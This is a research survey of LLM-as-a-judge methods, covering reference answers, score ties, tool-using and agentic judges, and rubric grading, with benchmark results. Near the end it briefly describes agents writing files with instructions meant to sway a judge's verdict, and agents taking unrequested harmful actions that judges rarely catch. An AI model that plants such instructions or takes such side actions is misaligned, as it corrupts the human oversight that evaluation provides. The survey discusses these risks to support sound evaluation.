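If a judge can grade only what it can solve, it will be least reliable on the hardest questions, where developers most need help. To test whether judges have this limit, Tan and colleagues had four models answer the JudgeBench questions themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the questions and judged 64.3% of the answer pairs correctly, while GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly. Tan and colleagues conclude that solving and judging abilities are closely related.

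Similar average scores for solving and judging do not show that a model fails at both on the same questions. They also hide differences between tasks. GPT-4o solved 59% of the mathematics questions and judged 75% of the pairs correctly, but in coding it solved 74% of the questions and judged only 60% of the pairs correctly.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, made the comparison question by question. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and three people marked each answer as correct or incorrect. After dropping the 14% of answers without a clear majority, Krumdick and colleagues used five of the models as judges. They then split the results by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself. These are the values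 of Cohen's kappa between GPT-4o and the human markers:

| Task, and whether GPT-4o had solved the question | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two answers, solved | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Choosing between two answers, not solved | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Grading one answer, solved | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Grading one answer, not solved | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

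Without a reference, GPT-4o agreed far less with the experts on questions it had failed to solve, and the other four judges showed the same pattern. Giving GPT-4o an expert's answer brought kappa back above 0.8, so most of the problem was that it did not know the answer, rather than that those questions are harder for anyone to grade. The claim therefore holds only for judges without a reference, since a judge with a correct one can grade answers to questions it cannot solve.

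The table also shows the limits of a remedy described earlier, in which Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve each problem first and then use its solution as the reference. This helps when the judge's solution is right, but otherwise the judge compares answers with a wrong reference. For GPT-4o choosing between two answers, kappa then fell from 0.30 to 0.16. Such mistakes are common. Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong result or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions.

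The judges also received deliberately faulty references, which looked like the experts' answers but reached a different result. On questions that GPT-4o could solve, kappa across the five judges was 0.69 with the expert's answer, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a faulty one. With an unrelated reference, taken from another question, it was 0.50, close to the figure for no reference. When the judges marked right answers wrong, they were mostly following their instructions, although in some cases a judge identified the reference as mistaken and overruled it.

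A model can write the reference answer if someone checks it. Reference answers written by GPT-4o and confirmed by experts gave a kappa of 0.61, within the margin of error of the experts' own. The judges were models from 2024. Newer models can solve more of these questions, so they need references less often, but the same problem should return on questions too hard for them.

### Choosing between two answers and grading one

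Pairwise accuracy can overstate how well a judge would accept or reject single answers. Suppose a judge gives every right answer 9 out of 10 and every wrong answer 8. It will always choose correctly between a right answer and a wrong one. But if the developer accepts everything that scores at least 7, the judge will let through every wrong answer, and its Youden index will be 0. A pairwise test also gives the judge information it would not normally have, namely that exactly one of the two answers is right.

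Judges often give a right and a wrong answer the same score. Jiang and colleagues had ten open models grade programs one at a time from 1 to 5, and between 37% and 60% of the pairs ended in a tie. The reasoning model QwQ-32B scored the right program higher in 46% of pairs, the wrong one higher in 7%, and both the same in 47%. With its ties broken at random, it would have been right about 69% of the time, compared with 77% when it compared the programs directly. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* reports that scores for free-text answers also tie often, bunch near the top of the scale, and change when the judge runs again.

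Picking the best of several answers is harder than choosing between two, because one mistake among several comparisons can lead the judge to pick a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues sampled five programs for each problem and counted a success only if the judge preferred the right program to every wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this 82% of the time on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 42% of the time on its own programs.

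### Finer scores, repetition and separate criteria

A tie may hide information that the judge has. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score, but an ordinary judge reports only one score. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and another a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4. It would most likely report 5 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 4.6 and 4.9.

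Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, used these averages to compare attempts by AI agents at long tasks. The method needs no training and works as follows:

1. The judge reads the task, one criterion and the records of two attempts, and scores each attempt on a scale with 20 levels.
2. A program reads the probability of every level and calculates the average score.
3. The judge repeats this several times, and the program averages the results.
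4. The judge does the same for two more criteria. For coding agents, the three are whether the attempt meets the task's requirements, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure.
5. The program converts the difference between the two final scores into a probability that one attempt is better, and uses these probabilities to rank all the attempts.

For criterion $c$ and run $k$, the average score of an attempt is

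$$s_{c,k} = \sum_{g} \phi_g \, q_{c,k}(g)$$

where $\phi_g$ is the numerical value of level $g$ and $q_{c,k}(g)$ is the probability the judge gives to that level. The attempt's final score is the mean of $s_{c,k}$ over all criteria and runs.

Comparing every pair of attempts takes a lot of computation when there are many, so the ranking method compares only some pairs. It first arranges the attempts in a random ring and compares neighbours, so each attempt appears once in first position and once in second. It then compares all attempts with the few that did best. With 20 attempts and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons instead of 190.

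Kwok and colleagues tested each part on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks for agents, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Moving from the coarsest scoring scale to one with 20 levels raised pairwise accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Increasing the number of runs from one to 16 raised it from 74.7% to about 77.5%. Accuracy was between 75.2% and 76.4% with each criterion alone and 78.3% with all three. These gains overlap, so they cannot be added together.

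The ordinary judge tied on 26.7% of comparisons in a single run, and the new method never did, but a judge that breaks ties can break them wrongly. Kwok and colleagues ran one difficult pair 100 times. A judge with a five-point scale was right 12 times, tied 88 times and was never wrong. Averaging the probabilities on the same scale made it right 69 times and wrong 31 times, and using 20 levels made it right 77 times and wrong 23 times. Both results are better than settling the 88 ties with a coin flip, which would be right about 56 times in all. But a developer who can send tied cases to a person may find the ties more useful than the extra guesses.

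Using the method to choose among finished attempts brought modest gains. When it chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each Terminal-Bench task, the success rate rose from 83.1% to 86.5%, a gain of three tasks out of 89. A perfect judge would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, choosing among attempts by three models solved 78.2% of tasks, compared with 76.8% for the best of the three alone. The difference is seven tasks out of 500, and OpenAI found faults in many more than seven of the benchmark's tasks.

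The improvement was much larger in robotics, where the judge watches two videos and picks the robot that made more progress. With the same model, accuracy on 500 pairs rose from 70.8% using ordinary scores to 87.4%. The basic method requires access to the model's probabilities, which some providers do not offer, but Kwok and colleagues describe a two-stage workaround.

### Judges trained on older outputs

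Developers sometimes fine-tune a smaller model as a judge because it costs less to run than a large one. The judge's training examples come from the models available at the time. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how such judges perform when grading newer models. They trained three models in three ways each, using pairs of right and wrong answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems. The answers came from weaker, mostly older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems. The team then tested the nine judges on answers from stronger models, which solved 42% to 50%.

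All nine judges did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. A mismatch between training and use explains this better than the possibility that stronger models make mistakes that are harder for any judge to spot. Retraining on the stronger models' answers raised accuracy on the same test by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Eight of the nine retrained judges also did worse on the weaker models' answers than on the stronger ones', the opposite of what one would expect if the stronger answers were harder to judge.

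The retrained judges did about as well as the judges they replaced on the weaker models' older answers, scoring between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher.

Fine-tuned judges had more trouble with new questions than with answers from new models. In 17 of 18 comparisons, they were less accurate on questions they had not been trained on, by as much as 10.2 points, even though the answers came from the same group of models. A developer who tests a fine-tuned judge on familiar questions will therefore overestimate its accuracy on new ones.

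### Replacing one judge with another

Developers who do not train their own judges still change them when a provider releases a new version. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) audits eight judges: four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. One of its four datasets, LLMBar, has pairs in which one answer clearly follows the instruction better. The other three rely on human preferences or ratings.

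Upgrading the judge model often made no measurable difference. Yang and colleagues compared each model with the next larger or newer one on every dataset, and only 2 of the 18 comparisons they tested showed a statistically significant change after correction for multiple testing. Both were between the smallest and second-smallest Qwen3 models. No MiniMax release was significantly better than the one before, although a test of this size could have missed small improvements.

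The results also show why questions with known answers are a poor test of a judge's taste. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 46% on LLMBar and the largest scored 68%, but on PandaLM, where the labels come from human preferences, they scored 78% and 77%. Tan and colleagues deliberately excluded taste from JudgeBench because they hold that style should matter only when both answers follow the instruction and are correct. Developers therefore cannot use JudgeBench scores to choose a judge of tone or humour.

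More accurate judges were less biased, but still showed some bias. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the MiniMax models'. Repeated votes by one judge helped little because its errors were closely correlated. Taking five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3's LLMBar score only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate each other for up to three rounds. This produced the largest changes in the audit, with gains of up to 32 points over the first round. However, the software did not keep the judges' full replies, and when it could not read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for the first answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from replacing these default votes with real ones. The debates did not clearly beat a good judge working alone. Qwen3-4B reached 89.7% when it debated GLM-5.1,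 a stronger model from another developer, but GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone.

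## Experiments that give the judge tools

A judge on CodeJudgeBench has to say which of two programs is correct without running either. In practice, a developer can let the judge run both programs, search the web, or open the files that an agent has changed. These tools can let the judge check what it would otherwise have to guess, but they also introduce new sources of error, and some judges become less accurate with them.

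### How a tool-augmented judge works

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term in its title for a judge that gathers evidence in several steps, as an AI agent would. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally. An ordinary judge goes straight from its prompt to a verdict, while an agentic judge first gathers evidence in a loop. At step $t$ it holds some material $m_t$, which at the start is just the output being judged and the instructions. A policy $\pi$ uses this material to pick an action $a_t$, such as a search. The action returns a result, $r_t = \Omega(a_t)$, which the judge adds to its material, so that $m_{t+1} = u(m_t, a_t, r_t)$. After the last step, $T$, the judge turns the collected material into a verdict, $v = g(m_T)$.

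At least one action must obtain evidence, check a specific point, or reconsider a judgment in light of another check. The definition includes some judges without tools, such as two that criticise each other's reasoning, but excludes collecting five overall scores and taking a vote.

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a judge that compares two answers with the help of three tools. It works as follows:

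1. A language model answers set questions about each answer, such as whether the text contains code worth running. Its replies determine which tools to use.
2. The fact-checking tool splits an answer into single claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, and searches the web for it. The code tool runs programs and can write extra unit tests. The third tool uses code to check arithmetic.
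3. A final call to the model reads the question, both answers and the tools' findings, and picks the better answer.
4. If no tool fits either answer, the system skips the second and third steps and returns the verdict of a plain judge. If a tool fits only one of the answers, the system chooses between the two routes at random.

Suppose such a judge receives the reply about loan interest. The function in it always returns 100, and the reply gives the central bank's rate as 4%.

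| Step | The Python function | The central-bank rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a tool | The reply contains code, so run it | The reply states a current fact, so search |
| Prepare the check | Write two tests: 1,000 at 5% for two years gives 100, and 2,000 at 3% for one year gives 60 | Rewrite "the rate is now 4%" as "the central bank's main rate was 4% on the day of the reply" |
| Run the tool | The function returns 100 both times | The search finds the bank's latest announcement |
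| Read the result | The second answer should have been 60 | The bank cut its rate to 3.75% the week before |
| Decide | The function is wrong | The claim is out of date |

Each step depends on the ones before it. If the user wanted compound interest, the first test should have expected 102.50, and using the test as written would lead the judge to reject a correct function. If the search finds the bank's rate for overnight deposits, the judge may reject a true claim about its main lending rate. The model still has to judge the explanation and the tone without tools.

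Developers can also let the judge choose its tools as it works. You et al. describe some judges that search only when their evidence looks weak, and others that use each result to decide what to check next. Among the 34 tool-augmented judges whose tools they classified, code execution and search were the most common kinds of tool.

### Results on facts, code and mathematics

Findeis and colleagues compared their system with plain judges on pairs of answers where they knew which was better. The table shows how often GPT-4o judges picked the better answer. The simple prompt only has the judge pick the better text, while the detailed prompt, from the Arena-Hard benchmark, also has it write its own answer for comparison.

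| Test pairs and prompt of the plain judge | Plain judge | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Hard programming problems, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH, simple prompt | 75% | 93% |
| RewardMATH, detailed prompt | 88% | 93% |

For the factual test, GPT-4o-mini wrote two long answers to each of 100 questions, and the researchers put one to three false names, numbers or dates into one of the two. Three human annotators agreed with the labels 77% of the time when they did not declare a tie. The system used its tools on about 98% of these pairs, so it scored about 80% regardless of which plain judge it fell back on. The detailed prompt alone raised the plain judge's score by 15 points, which left the system only two points ahead, a lead too small to rely on with 100 pairs. A developer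 could therefore have had most of the benefit of the tools from the prompt, without building any.

The gain on code is much larger, but the plain judges did unusually badly there. Each of the 310 pairs contained a correct solution that came with the problem and a failed solution by GPT-4. The plain judges chose the correct one only 26% to 42% of the time, worse than guessing. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the judges preferred code in the style of their own model family. Running the code largely removed this preference. The gain would probably be smaller if the same model had written both programs.

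The mathematics results conflict. One test used 116 school-level word problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, and paired its wrong answers with the right ones. The tool-augmented judges were right only about 56% of the time, and the plain judge with the detailed prompt beat all of them. On RewardMATH, which has 483 problems, the judges with tools clearly did better than those without. A likely reason for the difference is that running code doesn't help when GPT-4o misunderstands a word problem, because it then writes code for the wrong calculation.

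Tools also lowered accuracy by up to 9 points on pairs of simple programs from HumanEval, where plain judges based on GPT-4 models already scored above 97%. Findeis and colleagues suggest that running code added noise. The tools brought a small gain on short factual answers. On general chat and safety questions, which the tools were not meant for, the system fell back on the plain judge 74% of the time and lost at most about 2 points.

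The system's fixed steps mattered as much as the tools. When the researchers gave GPT-4o web search and a code interpreter without these steps, its accuracy did not noticeably improve on any of four datasets. With the detailed prompt, it also often failed to give its verdict in the required format. Newer models handle tools much better than GPT-4o, but this problem still appears in later experiments.

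### Training a judge to use its tools

*OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that can search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature. For each question, a model wrote one answer with the relevant document and one without it, and the researchers treated the answer written with the document as the better one. Prompting large models to search raised their average accuracy a little, from 54.1% to 62.8% for GPT-4o, from 58.3% to 63.2% for Claude Opus 4.1, and from 51.3% to 53.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1. A far smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 91.3% after training on 27,000 such pairs.

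That 91.3% overstates what search contributes. Hu and colleagues made the training and test pairs in the same way, so a judge could learn to recognize answers written from a document. Another small judge, RM-R1, reached 68.0% after training on the same pairs without a search tool. On two benchmarks from other sources, the search-trained judge averaged 78.5%, about the same as a text-only judge of the same size (78.1%). The search-trained judge used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so it could not have checked a current interest rate.

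The training reward has to make the judge search enough but not too much. Hu and colleagues rewarded correct verdicts and gave a bonus for choosing suitable tools only when the verdict was correct. The judge stopped searching and answered directly when they removed the bonus, and searched excessively when they gave it regardless of the verdict.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained judges to write and run Python code. Their TIR-Judge reasons in text, writes some code, reads what the code prints, and repeats this until it is ready to give a verdict. The reward for each attempt is

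$$R = R_c \times (0.1 + 0.9\,\mathbb{I}[R_t = 1 \wedge R_f = 1])$$

$R_c$ is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. $R_t$ is 1 if the code runs without errors and the judge makes no more than three calls. $R_f$ is 1 if the reply has the required format. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 only when $R_t$ and $R_f$ are both 1. A correct verdict receives a reward of 1 if the indicator is 1 and 0.1 otherwise, and a wrong verdict receives 0. For questions about safety or general helpfulness, the judge meets the format condition only if it runs no code, which trains it not to use the tool where code cannot help.

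The training set has about 26,000 preference pairs covering mathematics and other reasoning, programming, instruction following, helpfulness and safety. Human raters supplied some of the pairs. To make others, Xu and colleagues had several open models answer questions that a program could check, then paired right answers with wrong ones. One version of the judge first learned from about 10,000 examples generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other, TIR-Judge-Zero, learned only from its own attempts. After a first round of reinforcement learning, the researchers sampled four attempts per question and kept a short, correct one whose code ran without errors. They fine-tuned the original model on these attempts and then began reinforcement learning again.

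These are the percentages of pairs that the 8-billion-parameter models judged correctly:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, plain | Qwen3-8B with code, untrained | TIR-Judge-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness, average of five parts | 65.5 | 65.7 | 75.7 |
| Its part on checkable instructions | 58.4 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 61.3 | 52.5 | 68.9 |
| CodeJudgeBench | 60.8 | 54.9 | 69.3 |
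| RewardBench | 87.0 | 86.2 | 89.1 |
| RM-Bench | 77.9 | 77.3 | 83.7 |
| JudgeBench | 67.5 | 65.9 | 72.0 |

Without special training, Qwen3-8B did worse on five of the six benchmarks when it could run code. Only about 5% of its code had syntax errors, so it probably also chose poor checks or used the results poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model that also had no special training, gained 9 points on checkable instructions, gained nothing on CodeJudgeBench, and lost 3 points on RewardBench.

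The last column reflects both the training and the tool. To separate them, Xu and colleagues trained another judge on the same data with code execution switched off. The judge with code did better on reasoning and on following instructions, while the text-only judge did slightly better on chat and safety.

Tools help so much with judging instruction-following because code can fully check some requirements, such as letter counts, that language models are bad at checking. In one example, a user asks for a letter written entirely in capitals with at least 40 Os. TIR-Judge used a few lines of code to count 58 and 60 Os in the two replies, found lower-case letters in the second, and chose the first. Plain Qwen3-8B counted 23 and 20 by reading, but then preferred the second reply on the grounds that it had more Os.

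### A side-by-side comparison

You et al. compared five agentic judges with three text-only judges trained to reason. They used published scores where available and ran the missing tests themselves.

| Judge | How it works | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Runs code | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Model | Adds correctness checks to a preference score | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
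| Multi-Agent Verification | Several judges check one aspect each | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent | Picks a tool to suit the type of reasoning | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | Calls external tools | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Think-RM | Text only | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| RRM | Text only | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1 | Text only | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |

They conclude that there is "no uniform agentic advantage". TIR-Judge leads on the first two benchmarks, but the other four agentic judges all do worse than the text-only judges on the last two. The table may be slightly unfair to TIR-Judge. Its scores on the first two benchmarks match those Xu and colleagues report for TIR-Judge-Zero, but their paper gives that judge 72.0 on JudgeBench, which would put it first there too.

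The table compares whole systems with different base models and training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. VerifiAgent is the most informative case because it uses Qwen3-8B without further training. In Xu and colleagues' tests, plain Qwen3-8B scored 79.2, 69.3 and 64.9 on the same three benchmarks, even when it graded answers one at a time. VerifiAgent's extra steps seem to have made the model a worse judge, although the two teams' methods differ.

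All three benchmarks also consist of fixed pairs of answers, and a judge can often find the better answer by reading carefully. We can therefore learn little from them about tasks where the deciding evidence lies outside the text.

### Judging what an agent has done

An agent's report that it has finished a task does not show what is now in the spreadsheet or database. Zhuge and colleagues tested whether an agentic judge, which can inspect the files, is more accurate than a plain one. Three AI coding systems, all running on GPT-4o, attempted 55 small machine-learning projects with 365 requirements. Three experts judged every requirement separately, then debated until they agreed. On the work of one system, OpenHands, the agentic judge matched the experts' consensus about 90% of the time. The plain judge matched it 60% or 71% of the time, depending on whether it also saw a record of the system's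 actions.

Zhuge and colleagues also added the judge's abilities one at a time. Asking the model whether each requirement was met gave 65% agreement. Agreement rose to 76% when the judge also had a map of how the project's files fit together, to 82% when it could also read the files, and to 90% when it could also find the files relevant to each requirement. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the final combination using the same projects. The agentic judge cost about as much as the plain one for the whole evaluation ($31 compared with $30), but took two hours instead of 11 minutes.

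*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison by having judges grade 516 attempts at 155 tasks in web search, databases, file systems and office software. For the software tasks, the researchers replayed each attempt so that the judge could inspect the final state. They report F1, which combines the share of accepted attempts that are good with the share of good attempts the judge accepts. Tools raised GPT-5 mini's F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The two models gained most on presentation slides (31 and 25 points) and least on one type of database (2 and 6 points).

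F1 is a lenient measure here. If half of all attempts are good, a judge that accepts everything gets an F1 of 67, even though its Youden index is 0. Tools did not make up for every difference between models. DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools beat every judge tested without tools, but GPT-5 mini with tools scored below Gemini 3 Pro without them (75.1).

Increasing the judge's reasoning effort did not reliably improve its scores. GPT-5 mini scored 76.0 at medium effort and 73.8 at high effort. Allowing the judge more rounds of interaction with the software raised its scores, especially when the original limit was low. On some office tasks, judges did worse when they received both screenshots and a text description of the screen than when they received only one.

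Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHORIZON*, found a much less even pattern on long computer tasks. People wrote pairs of similar instructions that differed in one important requirement, and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Each recording counts as a success when paired with its own instruction and as a failure when paired with the other, even though the work looks complete. For example, someone draws a pentagon where the instruction asks for a triangle, then colours and exports the design as requested. The benchmark has 523 successes and 850 failures, and half of the recordings are longer than 120 steps.

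The plain judges received all the screenshots and actions at once. The tool-augmented judges chose which screenshots to open. They worked inside an agent harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its input. The table shows results on the 528 hardest items. Balanced accuracy is the average of the first two columns, so 50% means the verdicts are no better than chance.

| Judge (plain → with tools) | Successes accepted (%) | Failures rejected (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
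|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.4 → 71.8 | 80.7 → 90.0 | 68.6 → 80.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.9 → 67.4 | 47.2 → 71.1 | 66.5 → 69.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0 → 65.6 | 84.7 → 89.7 | 77.4 → 77.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 93.8 → 75.3 | 61.5 → 65.4 | 77.6 → 70.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.0 → 61.7 | 57.1 → 31.9 | 60.1 → 46.8 |

Lù and colleagues tested eight models with and without tools. Four did better with tools and four did worse. GPT-5.5's Youden index rose from 0.37 to 0.62, while Qwen 3.6 27B's fell from 0.55 to 0.41. Five of the eight became stricter with tools, rejecting more failures but also more successes. Whether the added strictness is an improvement depends on which error does more harm. A developer who uses the judge to filter training data may accept losing some good recordings to keep out bad ones.

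Lù and colleagues chose as the hardest items those that three open models with tools often misjudged. This may have put similar open models at a disadvantage, but the pattern was the same on the 683 easier items, where tools raised GPT-5.5's score from 84.4% to 92.6% and lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's from 96.0% to 93.6%.

One possible explanation is that weaker judges look at too little of the recording. On average, GPT-5.5 opened 12 screenshots, Qwen 3.6 27B six, and Gemma 4 31B one. A judge that opens six screenshots out of 120 can easily miss the one with the pentagon. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro opened 30 and barely improved.

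The harness also affects a judge's score. With the same prompt and items, Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6% in the Codex harness, 70.4% in OpenCode and only 51.2% in OpenHands. GPT-5.5 scored 3.7 points lower in OpenCode than in Codex. The plain judges also saw reduced screenshots, sometimes four to an image. The comparison with plain judges therefore measures a change in the whole set-up, and developers should test the exact combination of model and harness they plan to use as the judge.

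These results probably differ from those of Shi and colleagues because of what the tools add. In AJ-Bench, the judge could open the finished document, which the record of the agent's actions did not fully describe. In AgentHorizon, both kinds of judge had the same recording, and the tools only changed how the judge read it. Tools are most likely to help when they supply evidence the judge would otherwise lack and the model is good enough to find and use it.

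A developer may not need a judge if a tool can measure the required property directly. In *Can agents reliably design therapeutic antibodies?* (2026), judges with tools gave verdicts in line with those of ordinary programs on requirements that the tools could measure, but the judges made more tool calls than the programs needed. In AgentHorizon, one verdict by GPT-5.5 cost about 40 cents. A program is usually cheaper for requirements that a tool can measure, although it can also have faults.

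### New kinds of error

Findeis and colleagues inspected 30 cases in which their system used a tool and chose the wrong answer. All came from the chat and safety questions, which are outside the system's intended use, so they reveal little about its failures on code or long factual answers. In nine cases, the system had picked an unsuitable tool. Typically, the judge fact-checked the replies to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate one when it should have chosen the refusal. In 18 cases, the judge was wrong with or without tools, and six of these also involved an unsuitable tool. The researchers recommend running a tool only on the narrow range of tasks where it is likely to help.

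A suitable search can still return weak evidence. Ten websites may repeat a single press release, and a judge that counts them as ten confirmations will be too confident. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses a seven-level scale to grade how well separate sources support an answer. If all the support comes from one original source, a truthful answer can reach level three at most. For the central-bank rate, however, one source is enough if it is the bank's own announcement. The judge has to consider a claim's origin and publication date, as well as how many pages agree.

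The judge can also misread good evidence. For *EG-GRPO* (2026), a method for training search agents, people checked a judge's decisions on whether the retrieved text supported each of 67 claims. The judge was right on about 91% of them, though with so few claims its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 82% to 96%. Errors also add up in a long answer. At 91% accuracy, if errors were independent, the judge would get every claim right in only about 15% of answers with 20 claims.

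Whole research reports are harder still to judge. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested whether judges notice faults planted in the work of research agents. Several leading models found malformed tool calls more easily than statements that the evidence did not support. The most accurate judge of the final reports, GPT-5.3-codex, scored only 47.5%.

Zhuge and colleagues first gave their judge a memory of its previous verdicts, then removed it because a mistake about one requirement led to mistakes about later ones.

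Judges also tend to check whether the requested result exists and overlook what else the agent did. One AgentHorizon recording includes an unrequested update posted to a channel for all staff. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the recording, while GPT-5.5 rejected it. Across the benchmark, GPT-5.5 rejected the recording and correctly named the problem in only 24% of cases with a harmful side effect. The other tool-augmented judges did so in 12% or fewer. These figures exclude rejections for the wrong reason, so they understate how often the judges rejected such recordings.

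Finally, a judge that opens web pages or files reads text from other people or models, which may contain instructions meant to influence the verdict. The risk is greater when the judge inspects an agent's workspace, because the agent under evaluation may have written the files. You et al. also warn that a judge with access to live systems can itself cause damage. They recommend limiting what its tools may do, setting clear rules for when it must stop, and sending a case to a person when the judge cannot settle it safely. With enough human labels, a developer can set thresholds with statistical guarantees for when the judge should search further or abstain.

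## Comparisons with expert marks on rubrics, proofs and agent work

An LLM judge can use a tool to check whether a program runs or a source supports a claim. It is harder to check much of what makes a research report, a written proof, medical advice or a large coding job good, but experts can mostly settle it. Experts provide the gold labels for such work, and how often they agree with one another shows how much agreement to expect from the judge.

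### How a rubric divides a verdict

A judge that gives one overall score has to choose the criteria, check the output against them and weigh the results in one step. With a rubric, people set the criteria and their weights in advance, and the judge only checks whether the output meets each criterion.

Suppose the explanation in the loan reply reads: "The principal is the amount you borrow. If you borrow 1,000 at 5% for two years, you pay 50 each year, or 100 in all. Compound interest would cost you less." A teacher has written four rubric items, one of which deducts points.

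| Item | Points | Teacher's mark | Judge's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defines "principal" | +3 | Met | Met |
| Works through one example | +4 | Met | Met |
| States that the rate is per year | +3 | Not met | Met |
| Uses a technical term without explaining it | −2 | Met | Met |
| Score | | 5 out of 10 | 8 out of 10 |

The score is the total points for items marked as met, divided by the highest possible total. The judge marked one item wrongly because it inferred from "you pay 50 each year" that the rate is annual, which the explanation never states. Comparing the judge's marks with the expert marks reveals this error.

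The worse fault is that the explanation's last sentence is false, since compound interest would cost more. The comparison cannot reveal this because no rubric item covers whether the statements are true. Even a judge that marked every item perfectly would give the explanation the same score if the sentence were correct. Improving the judge can correct wrong marks but not this omission, which requires a better rubric.

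The teacher could add an item worth −3 for false statements, but a longer explanation could regain those points on other items. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 long web-search tasks, avoids this by arranging its criteria in a tree. Each leaf is a yes-or-no check, such as whether a cited page supports a stated price. If an output fails a critical item, the parent item scores 0. Non-critical items earn partial credit. Some items form a sequence, in which one failure cancels the rest. For example, an agent that finds the wrong paper gets no credit for its author's email address.

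For an item $v$ with critical children $K(v)$ and non-critical children $N(v)$, the score is

$$s(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any child in } K(v) \text{ scores below } 1 \\ \text{the mean score of } N(v) & \text{if all of } K(v) \text{ score } 1 \text{ and } N(v) \text{ is not empty} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a user asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget, an answer with three pieces that meet the requirements scores 0.6 if the total is within the budget and 0 otherwise.

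The trees have 50 nodes on average, and the largest has 603. Each task has its own script, which calls o4-mini to extract facts from the answer and check them. To test these judges, one evaluator marked 720 leaves by hand, covering two answers to each of 15 tasks, and disagreed with the judge on 35. A developer experienced in writing the scripts reviewed the disagreements and attributed 27 to mistakes by the evaluator. Of the other eight, three were plain mistakes by the judge, four involved text hidden in collapsed sections of web pages, and one came from sources that contradicted each other. Counting seven judge errors in 720 leaves gives an accuracy of 99%.

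That figure is probably too high. Nobody rechecked the 685 marks on which the evaluator and the judge agreed, and the person who settled the disagreements had helped build such judges. The benchmark took at least 1,000 hours of human work, much of it spent narrowing the criteria and testing the scripts. The evaluator approved all 15 rubrics, with small reservations about partial credit in two.

### RuVerBench: single items on reports and coding work

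Most rubrics do not have a hand-tested script for each task. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well judges mark ordinary rubric items. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 cases, each with one fixed output, one rubric item and a human label of met or not met. In 1,615 cases the output is a research report, averaging 7,100 tokens (the word fragments that models read). In the other 843 it is the full record of a coding agent's work, averaging 49,400 tokens.

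Two groups of annotators separately labelled every case and agreed on 90.4%, with a kappa of 0.81. The researchers settled each disagreement by going back to the evidence. They had already removed items that were ambiguous, depended on taste or combined several conditions, so the results show how judges perform on well-written items.

The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over four categories of item in each field. Random marking would score 50.

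| Judge | Research reports | Coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 91.5 | 80.8 |
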